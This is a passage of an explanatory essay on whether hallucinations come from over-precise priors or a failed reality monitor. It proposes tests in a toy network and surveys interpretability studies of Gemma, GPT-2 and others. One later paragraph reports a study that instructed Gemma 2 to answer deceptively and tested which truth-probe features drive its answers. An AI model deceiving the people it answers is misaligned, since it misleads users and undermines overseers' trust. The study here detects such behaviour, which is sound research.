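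### What each theory predicts

| Measure | Misweighted precision | Failed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| First-order content | Shifted towards the expectation | Normal, at least before any feedback |
| Response to evidence | Too weak | Normal |
| Unrelated imagery labelled real | No more than usual | More than usual |
| Confidence in false reports | High if the prior is too precise, lower if the evidence has too little weight | Low if it follows signal strength, high if the label itself makes a signal convincing |
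| Later learning | False expectations last too long | Imagined events may create new expectations |

Confidence is the least decisive of these measures because the monitor theory is consistent with either result. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest comparing d′ with meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence separates her correct answers from her errors. Faults in first-order processing might show up in d′, and faults in the monitor in meta-d′. The comparison should detect a noisy monitor, but a shifted threshold may leave both measures unchanged. So may a strong prior, unless more noise enters after the brain has combined the prior with the evidence.

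To test learning, a researcher could unfreeze the network's expectations and show it ten empty screens. If each trial moves the expected brightness a tenth of the way towards the new estimate, the expectation falls from 1 to 0.43 in the healthy observer and in the one with the monitor fault. It falls only to 0.82 in the observer with the prior fault.

Suppose the network also learns from any imagined tone that the monitor labels real. After ten imagined tones of strength 0.3, the observer with the monitor fault has gone from expecting silence to expecting a tone of strength 0.20, while the others have learned nothing. This is a small version of the distortion that Gershman predicts. A monitor fault can therefore create a false expectation, so the other measurements should come before any learning.

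### Moving a hallucination between networks

Swapping first-order states between networks is the most direct test of where the fault lies. If a researcher copies the estimate of 0.8 from the observer with the prior fault into the healthy network, the healthy monitor labels it real because it exceeds 0.5, so the hallucination moves with the state. The 0.2 from the observer with the monitor fault causes no hallucination in the healthy network, but the healthy observer's own 0.2 becomes a hallucination in the network with the lax monitor. A hallucination caused by stray activity would also move with the state, so the swap separates first-order faults from monitor faults, but researchers still need the slope to identify misweighted precision.

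Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came closest to this test in existing models. They injected the concept of an object and asked the model what it saw, but also whether someone had injected a thought and what the thought was. With a blank grey picture and a moderate injection, Gemma-3-27B named the thought without claiming to see it on 35% of trials. With no injection, it reported a thought on only 3 of 972 trials. When asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave the injected word 3% of the time, so the injection was not simply making the model say the word. None of the other five models clearly passed this comparison.

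Gemma's judgement of the source depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, which included a sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without that sentence, Gemma reported seeing the object in 65% of trials instead of 23%, with the same picture and injection.

Gemma never named the thought correctly when the question about injections came first. Adding a pattern of activity that favoured "yes" in a later layer raised correct reports to 39%, so the concept was already available. With a third version of the instructions, the same pattern made Gemma say "yes" more often, but correct reports stayed at about 3% and it still said it saw the object on about half the trials. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues call the first failure a closed "report gate" and the second a source error, but note that this does not establish two separate circuits. The added pattern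 is a crude way to move a threshold, because with the original instructions it mostly produced false alarms.

They also swapped internal states between pictures. A picture of another object reduced correct reports from 35% to 3%. Replacing that picture's internal states with a grey picture's from layer 15 onwards restored correct reports to 33%. Replacing them from layer 25 onwards did not, and Gemma then claimed to see the injected object on at least 69% of trials. By layer 25, the relevant information had already passed from the image to the text positions. A swap can therefore fail because it starts at too late a layer, even if it targets the right state.

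Gemma did detect some interference with the image, reporting an injection on up to 46% of trials when the image tokens were randomly disturbed. When the disturbance was a coherent visual pattern for an object, Gemma reported seeing the object on almost half the trials and hardly ever reported an injection. A monitor like Gershman's discriminator would behave this way, because it rejects poor imitations but accepts good ones.

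The experiment is less informative about the rival theory, because the researchers supplied new content and never changed the weight of a prior. It also shows that a test relying on yes-or-no questions would have missed most of the hallucinations. When the researchers injected absent objects into photographs, the objects appeared in up to 87% of Gemma's captions, but "yes" answers to direct questions about them rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%. Unrelated injections had a similar effect on those answers.

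### Why a cure does not reveal the cause

Weakening the prior can stop a hallucination even when the prior was normal. In the observer with the monitor fault, cutting the prior's precision from 1 to 0.25 lowers the estimate on an empty screen from 0.2 to 0.06. The observer stops reporting bright spots only because 0.06 is below even its lax threshold of 0.1, and its prior is now too weak. A researcher who knew only that the observer reported bright spots on empty screens might wrongly conclude that its prior had been too strong.

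It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame a healthy monitor. Raising the threshold to 0.9 stops the observer with the prior fault from making false reports on an empty screen, because 0.8 no longer passes.

Treating the wrong fault leaves some results abnormal, though. In the first case, the observer still mistakes the imagined tone for a real one. In the second, the estimate for an empty screen is still 0.8, and the observer now reports nothing when a dark spot appears. Only reversing the actual fault restores normal results on every test, so a rescue experiment is informative only if it includes all the tests, not just a measure of how often the hallucination occurs.

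### Doses, backups and recovery

Researchers often delete a component outright, which tests only one size of intervention. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this size is also uncontrolled, because setting a neuron to zero or to its average removes a different amount of signal on each input. In each of the four language models they tested on judging statements true or false, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They weakened or reversed the signal in those neurons by measured amounts and found that most of the downstream components they examined responded roughly linearly. Of 81 such components, 52 were counterweights, which supported the answer more as the main signal weakened.

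Two interventions in the test network have the same end result, but applying them in small steps would distinguish them. Lowering the threshold never changes the estimate, but the observer starts to report a spot on an empty screen once the threshold drops below 0.2. As the prior's precision rises, the estimate climbs steadily, and the false report begins once the precision passes 4.

Damage can also have little effect because another part of the network takes over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence about John giving a drink to Mary. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying "Mary". Removing them changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage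 as the combined effect of removing each group alone.

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in an intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They propose removing the main heads and then measuring how much the importance of each remaining component increases. If silencing a suspected monitor changes nothing, a researcher should try this before concluding that it isn't a monitor. Ahmad and colleagues would question the word "dormant", because seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit behaved as counterweights whose opposition was already present before any damage. On either view, deleting only the main component gives a misleading picture of what it does.

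Sudden silencing and permanent damage can have different effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain region in zebra finches whose sudden silencing disrupts singing at once. The birds recover from permanent damage to the region, which suggests that sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits. In mice preparing to move after a delay, activity in one half of a motor area recovers from brief silencing with help from the other half. When experimenters silence both halves, activity doesn't recover before the delay ends. A network with a separate monitor for each sense might behave similarly, so it would be worth silencing the monitors singly and together, both briefly and permanently.

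Hu and colleagues also distinguish between evidence that a component matters and evidence of what it does. If ablating a component reduces hallucinations, that shows only that the component matters. To identify it as a monitor, a researcher would have to predict in advance that the ablation would change the label but not the estimate.

### States the network would never reach

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose the network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of a state at the right-hand edge with the vertical position of a state at the top gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates eventually produces states outside almost any shape,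 and they found that three common methods produced such states.

Some departures from natural states are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others are misleading. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, then added the average difference between the classes to a B state. The answer changed to A, but only because the change activated a unit that stays inactive for every natural input. The network therefore never recognises natural A inputs this way, although the experiment would seem to show that it does. An intervention may also appear harmless in one context but change the answer in another.

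This is a serious problem for experiments on existing models, where researchers often use very strong interventions, as they did on the familiarity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A monitor that receives an unnatural state may label it real for reasons unrelated to its usual rule. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the models that score other models' answers, includes a check for such states. It measures how far an altered state lies from normal ones, relative to their usual variation, and flags any distance above 2. A large effect from a flagged state is suspect. Grant and colleagues caution that keeping states close to normal reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

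### Finding the monitor in an existing model

An existing model may have no single part to damage. Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma-3-27B detects injected concepts along one direction in its activity. For concepts the model usually detected, they replaced the component along the best candidate direction with that of a concept it usually missed. Detection fell from 66% to 39%. When they instead kept the original component and replaced everything else, detection fell to 44%, so both parts contribute to detection.

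Macar and colleagues traced the signal to "evidence carrier" features, which differ from concept to concept, and to shared "gate" features, which make the model answer "no" unless the carriers suppress them. Silencing one carrier might therefore make the model miss only a few concepts. A researcher could mistake this for a fault in how the model represents those concepts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports evidence of several mechanisms, so a test for a general monitor has to cover many kinds of content.

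A model's failure to report a problem is also poor evidence that it lacks a monitor. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%.

Researchers often look for a monitor with a probe, but such a probe, like the truth probes, may pick up information that the network never uses, such as the leftovers from earlier processing that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrate this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a network that counts shapes. In its last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing the shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activity did not change the answer. In the middle layers, where the probe did much worse, replacing the activity of one patch could change the answer from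 1 to 2.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for truth. They instructed Gemma 2 to answer deceptively and identified the features that a truth probe relied on most. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of the model's answers, while removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27%. Removing random features changed 1%. Removing the shared features mostly changed "true" to "false", whether or not "false" was correct, so they did not simply turn honesty on or off. A probe that distinguishes seen objects from imagined ones would need the same test. Removing its features should change whether the model treats an object as real without changing which object it represents.

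Feedback can also make the result of a state swap misleading. If the monitor strengthened accepted signals by 20% on each pass, as in the example of the imagined voice, the faulty observer's estimate of 0.2 for an empty screen would reach 0.60 after six passes. A researcher who swapped states at that point would wrongly blame the generative model, so she should copy the state on the first pass or block the feedback.

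### Results that would count against each theory

Before testing a network with an unknown fault, researchers should check that they can identify faults they have created themselves. Buck and colleagues recommend this for simulated listeners. One person could damage copies of the test network at random, and another could try to identify the damage from the measurements alone. If the second person often confused a strong prior with a lax monitor, the same measurements would not tell the two causes apart in any other system.

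Misweighted precision would be the wrong explanation for a network's hallucinations if the network's estimates responded normally to evidence, since the gains would then need no correction. The explanation would also be doubtful if the network often hallucinated things that its priors did not make likely.

The failed-monitor explanation would be wrong if copying the first-order state into a healthy network reproduced the hallucination on the first pass, and the original network's monitor still rejected unrelated imagery. Failing to find a monitor in an existing model would be weaker evidence against the explanation, because the monitor could be spread across the network or have backups.

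Some results would count against both causes. A shifted estimate with a normal slope and a working monitor would point to stray activity. If the monitor labelled a signal as imagined but the network reported it as real, the fault would lie in how the network selects its output, as it may in a language model trained with rewards for guessing.

The cause could also differ between hallucinating systems. Dijkstra and colleagues mention a proposal that healthy people who hallucinate have overactive sensory systems and normal monitors, while people with schizophrenia may have faults in both. A network with both faults would fail both sets of tests, and correcting only one would leave some of the errors.

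If no intervention could change the label without also changing the first-pass estimate, the network would have no separate monitor whose failure could cause hallucinations.
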